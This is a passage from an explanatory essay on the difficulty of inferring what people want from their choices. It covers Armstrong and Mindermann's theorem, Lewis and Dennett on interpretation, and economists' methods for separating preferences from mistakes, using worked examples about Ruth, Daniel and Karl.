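Charity allows Karl to disagree with us about some things. If his life has given him misleading evidence, we should attribute to him the errors we would have made with the same evidence. Lewis suggested that Karl and his interpreters should share roughly the same way of learning from evidence and the same basic values, with room for the effects of upbringing, such as a liking for raw eel. The principle is therefore broader than what machine-learning researchers tend to mean by charity, which is that a person's behaviour is close to optimal.

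Lewis thought that these principles belong to a common-sense theory of persons that everyone already knows, and that this theory defines the words "belief" and "desire". In their theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann count any function from reward functions to policies as a planner. Lewis could therefore reply that most of the resulting pairs of planner and reward function don't describe anything we would call a desire.

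His principles do exclude the degenerate pairs. The anti-greedy pair fails Rationalization, because Ruth would always have the best possible reason not to do what she does. The double negation of any sensible account also fails it. The indifferent pair passes Rationalization, but only because someone who wants nothing can't choose badly. It fails Charity, because we would want something in her place.

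The greedy pair gives Ruth a perfect reason for everything she does, so Charity has to exclude it too. According to Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation*, Lewis later held that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. He also ruled out a basic desire that one's life last an even number of weeks if one was born on a Monday, and be long otherwise. R_π, which gives Ruth a point for each thing she happens to do, is a much longer list of equally arbitrary desires.

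Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and infer that people must share some normative assumptions. Lewis's principles are a plausible guess at those assumptions.

Lewis's principles are less helpful with Daniel. In Lewis's terms, Daniel has a false belief in account A. When he is tired, he expects too little from exercise, and given that belief it is rational to watch television. In account B his low expectation is correct. Both accounts satisfy Rationalization. Charity doesn't clearly favour either, because we might make the same mistake or have the same change in taste ourselves. If Daniel had often exercised when tired and still expected so little from it, Charity would count against account A, because he would be ignoring good evidence. But he mostly watches television on those evenings, so he has little such evidence.

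### The bubble puzzle

Assuming that Karl is perfectly rational doesn't rule out every strange interpretation. Lewis sketched an example in the 1980s, and J. Robert G. Williams developed it into what he calls the *bubble puzzle* in *Representational Scepticism* (2016). Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw, out of reach. He hits the near end, and the notes fly up so that he can catch them.

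On the ordinary interpretation, Karl thinks he lives in a world like ours and wants to be rich in it. On the bubble interpretation, he is almost certain that nothing exists more than a few hundred miles away. He wants to be rich in a world like that, but doesn't care whether he would be rich or poor in an ordinary one. With invented numbers, and assuming that hitting the seesaw is certain to make him rich, the two interpretations compare as follows.

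| | Ordinary interpretation | Bubble interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the world is ordinary | 99% | 1% |
| Probability that the world is a bubble | 1% | 99% |
| Value of being rich or poor in an ordinary world | 10 or 0 | 5 or 5 |
| Value of being rich or poor in a bubble | 5 or 5 | 10 or 0 |
| Expected value of hitting the seesaw | 9.95 | 9.95 |
| Expected value of leaving it alone | 0.05 | 0.05 |

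The bubble interpretation swaps the probabilities and also swaps the values, so the changes cancel, like the two minus signs in a double negation.

Watching Karl for longer doesn't help, because for every ordinary world we can describe a bubble world in which he would see and do the same things. Any new evidence he gets rules out both or neither, so it never changes the odds between them. Williams proves, for a finite number of possible worlds, that this holds for all of Karl's choices. If we group the worlds that Karl can't tell apart by anything he sees or does, his choices depend only on each group's total probability and average value. We can rearrange his beliefs and desires within a group in any way that keeps those two numbers the same. In one variant, Karl has no opinions or wishes about anything outside the bubble.

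The proof depends on a particular theory of rational choice, in which an action's value is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is if the person takes that action. Williams found that the original argument fails under the rival theory that Lewis accepted, although he also describes ways to generalise it.

The puzzle would matter in practice to an assistant that can act in places Karl can't reach. Suppose Karl phones his brother in Australia every Sunday. On the ordinary interpretation, he wants his brother to be well. On the bubble interpretation, he thinks there is no Australia and wants to hear a cheerful voice on the phone, so a convincing recording would satisfy him just as well.

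A planner includes a person's beliefs, so these interpretations are two compatible pairs. Karl is fully rational in both, so we can't use Rationalization to choose between them. Charity lets us reject the one in which he thinks that the world stops a few hundred miles away, because nothing in his life has given him a reason to think so, and we wouldn't think so in his place.

Williams describes three possible reactions to the puzzle. We could accept that there is no fact about whether Karl ever thinks about distant places. We could give up the idea that his beliefs and desires are whatever makes sense of his choices and evidence. Or we could look for further constraints on interpretation, as Lewis did.

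### Is there a fact to be found?

Suppose two interpretations still satisfy every constraint equally well. *Realists* about belief and desire think at most one of them is true. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares this view to how we think about viruses. Whether someone has a virus is a fact about what is inside them, though an observer may have to guess. *Interpretationists* think having a belief is more like having style or talent, which depends partly on how we choose to look at a person.

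Dennett wanted to combine the two views. He described a method of prediction that he called the *intentional stance*. We treat something as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, which is mostly the relevant truths it has had a chance to learn. Then we work out what it ought to want, starting with survival, food, comfort and entertainment, and predict that it will do what best serves those wants. For Dennett, anything we can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs and desires, and its beliefs are the ones in the most predictive interpretation. He thought that whether the method works is an objective fact, but that there is no further fact about what the agent "really" believes.

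Dennett denies that this gives beliefs to everything. He imagines someone explaining that the lectern in his lecture room stays where it is because it thinks it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. He rejects this explanation because we already knew that the lectern would stay put, and we made up its beliefs and desires to fit. The greedy pair has the same fault, because we get R_π by copying Ruth's policy.

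But an observer who has Ruth's whole policy can predict what she will do without any account of her, so the intended pair doesn't add any predictive power either. Dennett discusses a similar case, in which Martians can predict all human behaviour from physics without thinking of people as wanting things. He argues that they would miss a real pattern. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers but would not notice that many other movements would also have ordered 500 shares in General Motors.

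In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argues that a pattern is real when there is a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list. One of his examples is a picture of 900 dots that alternate between ten black and ten white, with some errors. The pattern is real if stating the rule and listing the errors takes fewer than 900 bits.

This test can't pick out the intended pair, because the degenerate pairs are also far shorter than a list of everything Ruth would do. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a more realist test, in which a short program must compute the interpretation of a physical system. If the system is Ruth's policy, this test doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs either, since very short programs can compute them from the policy. To exclude them, Dennett needs his rules about what an agent ought to believe and want, just as Lewis needs Charity.

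Dennett thought that radically different interpretations of the same person were possible in theory but hardly worth worrying about in practice. He cited the computer scientist John McCarthy's comparison with secret codes, where a longer message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions. This is true if the key is short, but if the key can be as long as the message, the message can be decoded into any text of the same length. A planner that can be any function is like a key of unlimited length, so a longer record of Ruth's behaviour doesn't narrow down what she wants. Dennett's optimism is therefore reasonable only if we already assume that people are fairly rational.

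Dennett did accept that less radical disagreements could last. In *Real Patterns*, two observers called Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently. They agree about most things, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Each is sometimes wrong and attributes the errors to noise, and in the long run neither predicts better than the other. Dennett says that even if Ella does kill herself, Brown's interpretation need not be the true one, because both observers may have found real patterns.

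Davidson saw such disagreements as less serious and compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Accounts A and B don't quite fit either comparison. Their supporters, unlike Brown and Jones, always agree about what Daniel will do, yet an assistant would act differently depending on which account it accepted.

Lewis was closer to the realists. Elliott quotes him as calling himself a "robust realist" who took beliefs and desires to be inner states that cause behaviour, and reports that he came to think his 1974 paper "too behaviouristic". In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis also argued that we should interpret people in general before we interpret Karl. He compared Karl to a faulty pocket calculator. If an electrical state stores a number in every other calculator of that model, it stores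 the same number in the faulty one, even if the fault stops it from having its usual effects. In the same way, a state of Daniel's might count as misjudging exercise because of what that state does in most people. This gives the observer more evidence, but the theorem still applies to the combined behaviour of everyone.

For a realist, then, the theorem shows that behaviour is not enough evidence. Daniel either misjudges exercise or doesn't, and an assistant that acts on the wrong account makes a mistake, even if nobody ever finds out. An interpretationist would say that if accounts A and B are equally good by every standard of interpretation, there is no fact about which is correct, so an assistant could not discover one by collecting more evidence.

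Lewis accepted that there would be some cases like this. Perhaps no interpretation of a compulsive thief's confused desires satisfies every principle, and several do about equally well. In his postscripts, he suggests that we could then attribute to a person only what all the best interpretations have in common. On both accounts A and B, Daniel is better off exercising when he is rested, so an assistant could act on that without intervening on evenings when he is tired. This works only once the constraints have excluded most of the pairs compatible with his behaviour, because the full set of compatible pairs has nothing in common.

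Lewis did not believe that two very different interpretations could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he wrote, the proof would only show that we hadn't found all the constraints. He called this a credo, and it is hard to see what could count against it.

### Discovering what people want, or defining it

Armstrong's own view is close to Dennett's. *Learning values, or defining them?* compares two questions. The first is whether there is a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars. We can't be certain, but we think it is either there or not. The second is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which Diego Maradona scored with his hand and the referee allowed the goal. We already know everything relevant about the match, and the answer depends on whether "won" refers to the official result or to a victory within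 the rules.

Armstrong thinks that what people want is usually more like the match. Researchers tend to describe their procedure, P, as a way of estimating a person's true reward function, R. In his view, most of them are really proposing P as a definition of what the person wants. When P gives strange results, someone who believes in R will try to make P converge on it, while someone who sees P as a definition will ask whether it is a good one. Armstrong recommends the second approach even to people who believe that R exists, because nobody has yet defined R well enough to tell whether a procedure is getting closer to it.

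On this view, what people want is only partly a matter of definition. The facts still rule out many answers, just as no sensible definition of winning would make France the winner of the match. Lewis also thought that definitions play a part, but he held that common sense has already settled what "desire" means, so anyone who changes the definition is talking about something else. Armstrong leaves more of the definition open, to be chosen according to what we need it for.

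A realist could object that people sometimes discover they were wrong about what they want. Suppose Ruth cycles home every evening for a week and finds that she prefers it to the bus. If her wants depend on a definition, it isn't clear what she discovered. Armstrong could reply that a good definition would take such experiences into account. But then someone has to decide how much they should count, and whether a tired Daniel is a worse judge of his evenings than a rested one. If these are decisions about whose judgement an assistant ought to follow, rather than further facts about Daniel, the comparison with Hume is fair after all.

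## How do economists separate preferences from mistakes?

Economists use people's choices to work out whether a tax or a pension rule makes those people better off. A choice made in error is poor evidence of what is good for the person who made it, so economists too have to decide whose judgement to trust. In trying to deal with such errors, they found results closely related to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem years before 2017, along with several practical ways around them.

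### Revealed preference

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to build the theory of consumer behaviour on choices alone, without assumptions about what goes on in a shopper's mind. Someone who takes x when they could have had y *reveals* a preference for x. The main requirement is a consistency condition called the weak axiom, under which a person who chooses x when y is available never chooses y when x is available.

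Judging people's welfare from their choices requires two more assumptions, which Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) state formally in *Choices, situations, and happiness*. The first is that people choose what will make them happiest. The second is that their happiness with an outcome doesn't depend on what other options they had. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that without the second assumption, even unlimited data from a perfectly rational person reveals nothing about which situations are good for that person.

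One of their examples comes from experiments on sharing money. Most people would rather have $11 for themselves and $25 for a stranger than $10 each. Suppose Ruth shares this preference. Her happiness is 6 if she picks the generous split and 4 if she picks the equal one, because she would feel guilty about costing the stranger $15. If the experimenter simply gave her and the stranger $10 each, she would feel neither guilt nor envy, and her happiness would be 8. She is best off with no choice, but her choices cannot show this. If the experimenter offers to remove the generous option, she declines, because accepting would also cost the stranger $15.

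The general proof relies on the fact that adding the same number to a person's happiness with every option on a menu doesn't change which option is best. So for any record of choices and any menu, there is a rational person who makes exactly those choices and is happiest with that menu. Ruth's commute also left one number per state undetermined, but we could work them out from a second environment. That doesn't work here, because every new environment is a new menu with its own undetermined number.

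Kőszegi and Rabin think the assumption about menus is harmless in most economic work, but they argue that economists assume it rather than infer it from the data.

### Beliefs and tastes in bets

Some mistakes are false beliefs, which economists can check against the facts if they can find out what someone believes. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Kőszegi and Rabin adapt a standard procedure for finding this out. Ruth reports a probability q that it will rain tomorrow, and the experimenter draws a random number r between 0 and 1. If r is below q, Ruth gets a ticket that wins $1 with probability 1 − r if it rains. Otherwise, she gets a ticket that wins $1 with probability r if it stays dry. If she thinks the probability of rain is p, the rain ticket is better when p(1 − r) > (1 − p)r, that is, when p > r. She therefore does best by reporting q = p.

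This works only if a dollar is worth as much to Ruth in the rain as in the sun. If it is worth v₁ when it rains and v₂ when it is dry, her best answer is:

q = p v₁ / (p v₁ + (1 − p) v₂)

Suppose she names 0.75, although it rains on only half of such days.

| Account of Ruth | Her probability of rain | Value of $1 in rain | Value of $1 when dry | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She overestimates rain | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
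| She needs money more in the rain | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| She underestimates rain and needs money much more in it | 0.25 | 3 | 1/3 | 0.75 and 0.25 |

In the last two rows her utility is *state-dependent*, meaning that the same prize is worth different amounts to her in different states of the world, perhaps because she takes a taxi when it rains. Her choices among bets on the weather depend only on the product of probability and value in each state, so all three accounts fit every such choice. The bubble interpretation of Karl similarly offset a change in beliefs with a change in desires.

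The accounts imply different advice. If Ruth is offered either $10 if it rains or $25 if it stays dry, she takes the $10, because she gives rain a weight of 0.75 and dry weather a weight of 0.25, which makes the options worth 7.5 and 6.25 to her. Under the first account, this is a mistake that costs her $7.50 on average. Under the second, she chose correctly. Under the third, she also chose correctly, but she generally bets far too little on rain.

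Leonard Savage's theory of subjective probability (1954) derives a single probability from a person's choices by assuming that the value of a prize doesn't depend on which state of the world occurs. Kőszegi and Rabin make the same assumption and acknowledge that it sometimes fails. For example, an investor who owns stocks will be poorer if the market falls and will probably need money more, so the investor's bets on the market reflect that need as well as beliefs.

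### Mistakes that bets can reveal

The assumption is much safer for a coin toss. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin imagine a woman who chooses between pairs of prizes. She wins the first prize in a pair if a fair coin lands heads and the second if it lands tails.

| Tosses she has just seen | She chooses | She rejects |
|---|---|---|
| None | ($120, $90) | ($85, $120) |
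| Three heads | ($85, $120) | ($120, $90) |
| None | ($90, $120) | ($120, $85) |
| Three tails | ($120, $85) | ($90, $120) |

After a coin lands heads three times in a row, a bettor gives up $2.50 on average to bet on tails. If she values money in proportion to its amount, she must think the chance of tails is at least 54%. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that she commits the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads.

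Knowing what mistake someone is making can help an economist infer her tastes. After a coin lands heads three times, she prefers a bet that gives her four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that gives her five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. If she wrongly thinks tails is now more likely, she is accepting less fruit to get oranges in the case she thinks likelier, so she must like oranges more than apples. An economist who assumed she made no mistakes might conclude instead that her tastes change with how the coin lands.

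Her choices don't prove this, because she might know the odds and simply enjoy betting on a change. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that a model of a fully rational person can reproduce any behaviour that a theory of mistakes predicts, and can lead to either the same conclusions about welfare or the opposite ones. They reject the rational model here because it requires bizarre tastes, and because the gambler's fallacy also predicts what people will do in other settings.

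Sometimes it is clear that a person has made a mistake but not which one. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, a pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without an anaesthetic, and would commit herself to that if she could, but she asks for one during labour. Her prediction was wrong, and which choice to respect depends on why. It may be the later one, if she couldn't imagine the pain beforehand, or the earlier one, if she lacked self-control in the moment.

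Kőszegi and Rabin also describe someone very like Daniel, who bets on exercising, always watches television instead, and would have committed to exercise in advance. They explain this as overconfidence about self-control, which fits account A. But account B fits too if Daniel, while rested, doesn't foresee how little he will enjoy exercise when he is tired. They suggest treating such cases like any other scientific dispute, by looking for a situation where the two theories predict different behaviour. As with the friend who waits for Daniel at the gym, this works only if neither side may add new details to its theory after every experiment.

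Economists can also ask people which of their choices they regard as mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave laboratory participants an incentive to report which axioms of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choices that broke those axioms. Many wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit them. This is good evidence about what people regard as a mistake on reflection, if we trust the reflective judgement more than the original one.

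### Ranking options without a theory of mistakes

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge welfare without saying which choices are mistakes. They define welfare by choice itself, instead of by wants that lie behind it, an approach that Bernheim traces back to the origins of revealed preference. They describe each choice situation as a menu X together with an *ancillary condition* d. This is a feature that may affect the choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant to welfare, such as the order of the options on a list. Write C(X, d) for the options that the person is willing to choose. Then x ranks above y, written x P\* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available:

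x P\* y means that y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in which X contains both x and y

This ranking can't be circular. If a ranked above b, b above c and c above a, the person could never choose anything from a menu of all three, and Bernheim and Rangel assume that people always choose something. They also prove that P\* is the most informative ranking that never contradicts a choice, meaning that any other such ranking leaves undecided every pair that P\* leaves undecided.

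Even so, it may contain very little. Suppose Daniel has four ways to spend an evening, and picks the highest available option in one of these orders:

| Evening | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | Gym | Walk | Television | Cleaning the oven |
| Tired | Television | Walk | Gym | Cleaning the oven |

If tiredness is an ancillary condition, P\* ranks only three of the six pairs, and cleaning the oven is the worse option in all three. The walk counts as an optimal choice even though Daniel never picks it from the full menu, because he chooses it over the gym when tired and over television when rested. An assistant that relied on P\* would learn only that it should not choose cleaning the oven for him. If he chose to clean the oven over everything else on one unusual evening, P\* would not rank any of the pairs.

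An observer with Daniel's complete policy would know what he would do when drunk, hypnotised or under threat, so very few rankings would hold across all his choices. Bernheim and Rangel recognise this problem and let the analyst exclude choices that people make when confused or manipulated. But deciding which choices to exclude is a judgement about the planner.

Deciding what counts as an ancillary condition requires a similar judgement. Bernheim and Rangel say that hunger does not count, because it is part of what a person experiences. Tiredness could be classified either way.

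| How the analyst treats tiredness | Ranking on a tired evening | Account it matches |
|---|---|---|
| As part of Daniel's experience | Television above gym | B |
| As an ancillary condition | No ranking | Neither |
| As an ancillary condition that makes his choices unreliable, so the analyst discards them | Gym above television | A |

The analyst therefore still has to decide between A and B, but the method makes that decision visible. The method rules out account C from the start because it always counts a choice in favour of the chosen option.

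### Starting from a model of the error

Economists can learn more about people's preferences from their choices if they first state how those choices go wrong. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes one such model, published by Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein in 2008. In the model, a person has fixed underlying preferences, but the way the options appear (the *frame*) triggers a rule of thumb that affects which one the person picks.

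For a simple illustration, suppose a canteen always sells apples, nuts and cake, and changes only which of them is at eye level.

| At eye level | Daniel takes |
|---|---|
| Apple | Apple |
| Nuts | Nuts |
| Cake | Apple |

From these choices, P\* ranks apples and nuts above cake but doesn't rank apples against nuts. Suppose we also know that Daniel takes whatever is at eye level unless it is the snack he likes least, in which case he looks properly and takes his favourite. Then cake must be his least favourite and apples his favourite, so we have his whole ranking.

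The extra information comes entirely from the rule. Someone with the opposite ranking would make the same choices if they took whatever was at eye level unless it was their *favourite*, in which case they took the snack they liked least. This is the double negation again, and we reject it because we don't believe people choose like that.

Infante and colleagues call the general approach *preference purification*, and describe a medical version by Han Bleichrodt and others. In it, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who earlier answered a survey about hypothetical risks. The answers are inconsistent, so the doctor fits a model in which people distort probabilities and give extra weight to losses. The doctor then removes both distortions and uses the corrected model to choose the treatment.

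Infante and colleagues object that this assumes a rational agent inside the person, whose consistent preferences would appear if psychological errors were removed. In one experiment they cite, students who had just been given a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The two valuations are inconsistent, but nothing shows that the first is too high or the second too low.

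They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has flawless reasoning, memory and self-control but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe is more likely to take the cream cake if it is displayed prominently. They ask whether the cake's position would affect SuperReasoner's choice too. It is hard to see why it wouldn't, since wanting a cake because it caught your eye isn't an error of logic or memory. If better reasoning wouldn't give SuperReasoner a fixed preference, removing the errors from Joe's choices can't recover one.

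Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, as when people pay more than they need to for identical electricity because the tariffs are complicated. Their objection applies to tastes, where there is no outside standard such as price. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that we can define purified preferences by how well they fit together, without assuming that a reasoner inside the person works them out. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but many consistent sets of preferences may be equally close to what Joe does, and consistency alone doesn't show which is his. This problem differs from having too little data, because for some choices the intended pair that an observer is looking for may not exist.

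### Choices with later consequences

The closest economic work to inverse reinforcement learning is *dynamic discrete choice*, the study of repeated choices that affect a person's later options. Its models usually assume that people maximise the total reward they expect. The economist may still not know the rewards, the discount factor γ or the person's beliefs about where each action leads. With Boltzmann choice and β = 1, the observed probabilities give only differences in value:

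log [P(a | s) / P(b | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

Rawat and Rust credit several works with showing that these differences can't determine all three unknowns, including one by Rust in 1994 and one by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. Ruth's commute has four rewards, one discount factor and four beliefs, one for each action in each state, but her policy supplies only two numbers.

Suppose Ruth is considering a training course. It takes 4 units of effort now and may bring a promotion next year, which she values at b. If she thinks the chance of promotion is p, the course is worth pγb to her today. She is as likely to enrol as not, so pγb equals 4.

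| Account of Ruth | p | γ | b | pγb | Value if promotion came a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, mildly interested in promotion | 0.5 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Impatient, very interested | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Patient, very interested, pessimistic | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20 | 4 | 3.2 |

If half of the people who take the course get promoted, an adviser should leave the first Ruth alone and tell the third that her chances are better than she thinks. What the adviser should do for the second depends on whether her impatience is a preference or a mistake.

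The last column gives Ruth's probability of enrolling in a second course that costs the same but leads to the same promotion after two years. The probability is about 31% for the first and third Ruths and about 8% for the second. The delay separates impatience from a weak interest in promotion, as long as Ruth discounts every year at the same rate, but it doesn't separate the first Ruth from the third.

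To separate preferences from mistakes, economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This assumption sets p to 0.5 and rules out the third account. Rawat and Rust report a 2020 result by Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord that rational expectations, together with certain restrictions on rewards, are enough to determine the discount factor. More often, economists choose the discount factor in advance.

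Even when γ and the beliefs are known, observed choices leave one number per state undetermined in the rewards. Economists can determine it by assuming they know the reward of one action in each state, or by giving the reward function a simple form with few unknowns. Rawat and Rust warn that the first assumption is "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model still fits the observed choices perfectly but may fail to predict what people will do when conditions change.

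They illustrate how little a perfect fit proves with a reward function that anyone can write down without studying the person:

R(s, a) = log P(a | s)

If Ruth cycles on 73% of mornings, cycling scores −0.31 and the bus −1.31. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so every future state is worth exactly zero to her. She therefore has no reason to look ahead, and her choices match the observed ones. This is the noisy-choice version of the greedy pair.

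With suitable restrictions, the models have been useful. Rawat and Rust describe a study of the Danish car market, where taxes on new cars had always been so high that past data couldn't show what a cut would do. The researchers estimated buyers' preferences and simulated the effects of different taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would benefit most Danes, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. In another study, researchers used the text of serialised fiction to estimate how much readers value each chapter. To settle the values the data couldn't determine, they set the reward for stopping at zero. They found that publishers would earn more by charging for the most gripping episodes and leaving weaker ones free.

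Researchers studying professional tennis reversed the usual method by assuming that the reward was 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, then inferring players' beliefs from where they chose to serve. They attributed poor choices to false beliefs about which serves would win. This is convincing because tennis has an agreed aim, unlike Daniel's evenings.

Rawat and Rust also cite cases in which a model fitted to a control group correctly predicted how another group would respond to a new policy. Some predictions don't depend on which of the possible reward functions is true. But Rawat and Rust report relatively little work on recovering the rewards of people who are not fully rational, or on telling whether such people have false beliefs or can't work out the best action.

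### What Armstrong and Mindermann added

Kőszegi and Rabin's theorem has the same form as Armstrong and Mindermann's. In both, the observer has unlimited data, those data fit any conclusion about what is good for the person, and the researchers call the proof trivial because it is so short. Kőszegi and Rabin keep the person rational and let happiness depend on the menu, while Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner vary as well. Work on dynamic choice lets beliefs vary, which changes part of the planner, but the people in these models still pursue what they want. None of these economic results therefore covers someone who systematically pursues the opposite of what they want. However, economists had worked out in much more detail which restrictions make the answer unique.

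Armstrong and Mindermann's simplicity argument challenges how economists often choose between explanations that fit equally well. Kőszegi and Rabin recommend the gambler's fallacy partly because it is parsimonious. It is simpler than a separate taste for every kind of bet, but another explanation is about as short. Under the gambler's fallacy, the woman thinks the chance of tails after three heads is 60%. Under the other explanation, she knows it is 50%, but anything she wins on tails is worth 1.2 times as much to her as usual, and anything she wins on heads 0.8 times as much. Multiplying the chance she assigns to each outcome by the relative value of winning on it gives 0.6 for tails and 0.4 for heads in both cases. The two explanations therefore agree about every bet, whether the prizes are dollars or fruit, and both imply that she prefers oranges.

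Kőszegi and Rabin's other reason for choosing the fallacy is that it applies across many settings, but that doesn't separate these two accounts either. Almost everyone would still choose the fallacy, because it is hard to believe that anyone enjoys an orange more when it comes from a coin that landed tails. An observer who had only the woman's bets and a preference for short explanations could not make this judgement about what people care about.

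## Which extra assumptions make the inference possible?

An observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption* to dismiss the idea that the woman enjoys her winnings more on tails. Armstrong's essay *Normative assumptions* defines one as any assumption that favours one planner–reward pair over another when both produce the same policy.

Adding a normative assumption amounts to changing the observer's starting probabilities. Suppose an observer thinks accounts A and B of Daniel's evenings are equally likely. The observer then assumes that tiredness usually impairs people's judgement, and so favours A by three to one. Further observation alone never changes those odds. An observer can also apply an assumption later, by adjusting the odds whenever a particular event occurs, such as Daniel saying that he wishes he had gone to the gym. The two methods are mathematically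 equivalent, though one may be much easier to compute.

Armstrong again sees this as defining what a person wants, not discovering it. A reader objected that this view assumes anti-realism. A realist could use the same assumptions but regard them as claims that are either true or false, even though behaviour can't test them.

Researchers have proposed assumptions that restrict the planner or the reward function. They have also proposed assuming that what people say can be used to label their errors.

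| Assumption | What it restricts | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better options are more likely | Planner | People who pursue the opposite of what they want | How much anything matters to the person |
| Errors come from a list of known biases | Planner | Every other habitual error | Whether a listed bias is really a taste |
| People can plan only so far | Planner, and in practice the list of goals | Goals that would make no sense of a failed plan | Goals that are not on the list |
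| Behaviour is at most a stated amount worse than the best | Planner and reward together | Rewards under which the person does very badly | Caring about nothing |
| Some details matter to nobody | Reward | Tastes for irrelevant details | Which details are irrelevant |
| People recognise their own errors | Labels | Accounts that contradict what people say | When people are sincere and right |

### Better options are more likely

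For a single choice with no later consequences, Boltzmann rationality implies:

log [P(bicycle) / P(bus)] = β × [R(bicycle) − R(bus)]

An observer can measure the left side by counting Ruth's journeys. If she cycles on 73% of mornings, the left side is about 1. The right side is the product of β and the difference in reward, and counting more journeys cannot determine the value of each factor separately.

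| β | R(bicycle) − R(bus) | Account of Ruth | Average loss per morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | Careful, with a slight preference for cycling | 0.027 |
| 1 | 1 | In between | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 10 | Careless, with a strong preference for cycling | 2.7 |
| −1 | −1 | Prefers the bus, and usually picks the worse option | 0.73 |

If this is the only choice we care about, the top three rows differ only in their units. The difference matters when we compare different kinds of choice. Suppose Ruth picks one pension fund over another 73% of the time. If her β is the same for both kinds of choice, she cares as much about the fund as about the bicycle. But pension funds are hard to compare, and if her β for them is only a tenth as large, the right fund matters ten times as much to her as the bicycle. An assistant with an hour to spare should then spend it on her pension. Using one β for every choice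 assumes that the first case holds.

The bottom row is the double negation again, because a negative β makes worse options more likely, which cancels the minus sign on the reward. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows only coefficients of 0 or more, which rules out the bottom row. This assumption is reasonable for people, but Ruth's journeys provide no evidence for it. Her journeys couldn't count against the formula itself either, because it can match any percentage between 0 and 100 when the rewards can be chosen freely.

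Difficult decisions can make up for some of what an observer doesn't know about the planner. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, and whose preferences are how they weigh one kind of mistake against the other. A doctor, for instance, might treat any patient whose chance of having a disease is above 20%. If the doctor weighs the risks correctly, they must consider missing a sick patient four times as bad as treating a healthy one. An observer learns this ratio from the borderline patients, because nearly any doctor would treat patients who are almost certainly ill and send home those who are almost certainly well.

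The paper proves that preferences are easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain, and that under certain conditions an observer can identify them exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally. The observer still has to assume those conditions or support them with evidence other than the person's choices. If our doctor overestimates every risk, for example, the 20% threshold gives the wrong ratio, and the observer can't detect the mistake from a record of who got treated.

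### Errors come from known biases

An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will mistake habitual errors for preferences, and so conclude that someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit wants to smoke. Evans and colleagues therefore build particular biases into the planner, then infer from the same behaviour both what the person wants and how strong the biases are.

One of these biases is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. If k = 1 and each step is one day, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 to the person today, so they prefer $100 now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the discounted values are about $3.44 and $3.23. The person plans to wait for the larger sum, then switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

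In the main example, Alice can eat at a vegetarian café or at either of two identical donut shops, one of which is on the way to the café. Suppose a café meal is worth 10 to her and a donut 4, that k = 1, and that she makes no random errors. These numbers are invented and simplify the original model, which gives each meal an immediate and a delayed value.

| Where Alice is | Nearer donut shop | Donut shop on the way | Café |
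|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4/3 = 1.33 (2 steps away) | 4/4 = 1 (3 steps) | 10/6 = 1.67 (5 steps) |
| At the door of the shop on the way | Behind her | 4/1 = 4 (0 steps) | 10/3 = 3.33 (2 steps) |

Alice is *naive*, meaning she expects to keep ranking the options as she does now. She sets out for the café, reaches the donut shop and goes in. Beth has the same tastes but is *sophisticated*, so she predicts her own choices correctly. She knows that the direct route would end in a donut worth only 1 to her now. A six-step detour that avoids the shop is worth 10/7, or about 1.43, so she takes it. If there were no detour, she would go straight to the nearer donut shop.

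An observer can run this reasoning backwards. If Alice is naive, k is 1 and a donut is worth 4, then the café must be worth more than 8, or she would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and less than 12, or she would have walked past the second one. She therefore prefers the café, although she ate a donut. An observer who allows only random errors has to assume the errors are very large, because Alice's route is a poor way to reach either kind of food.

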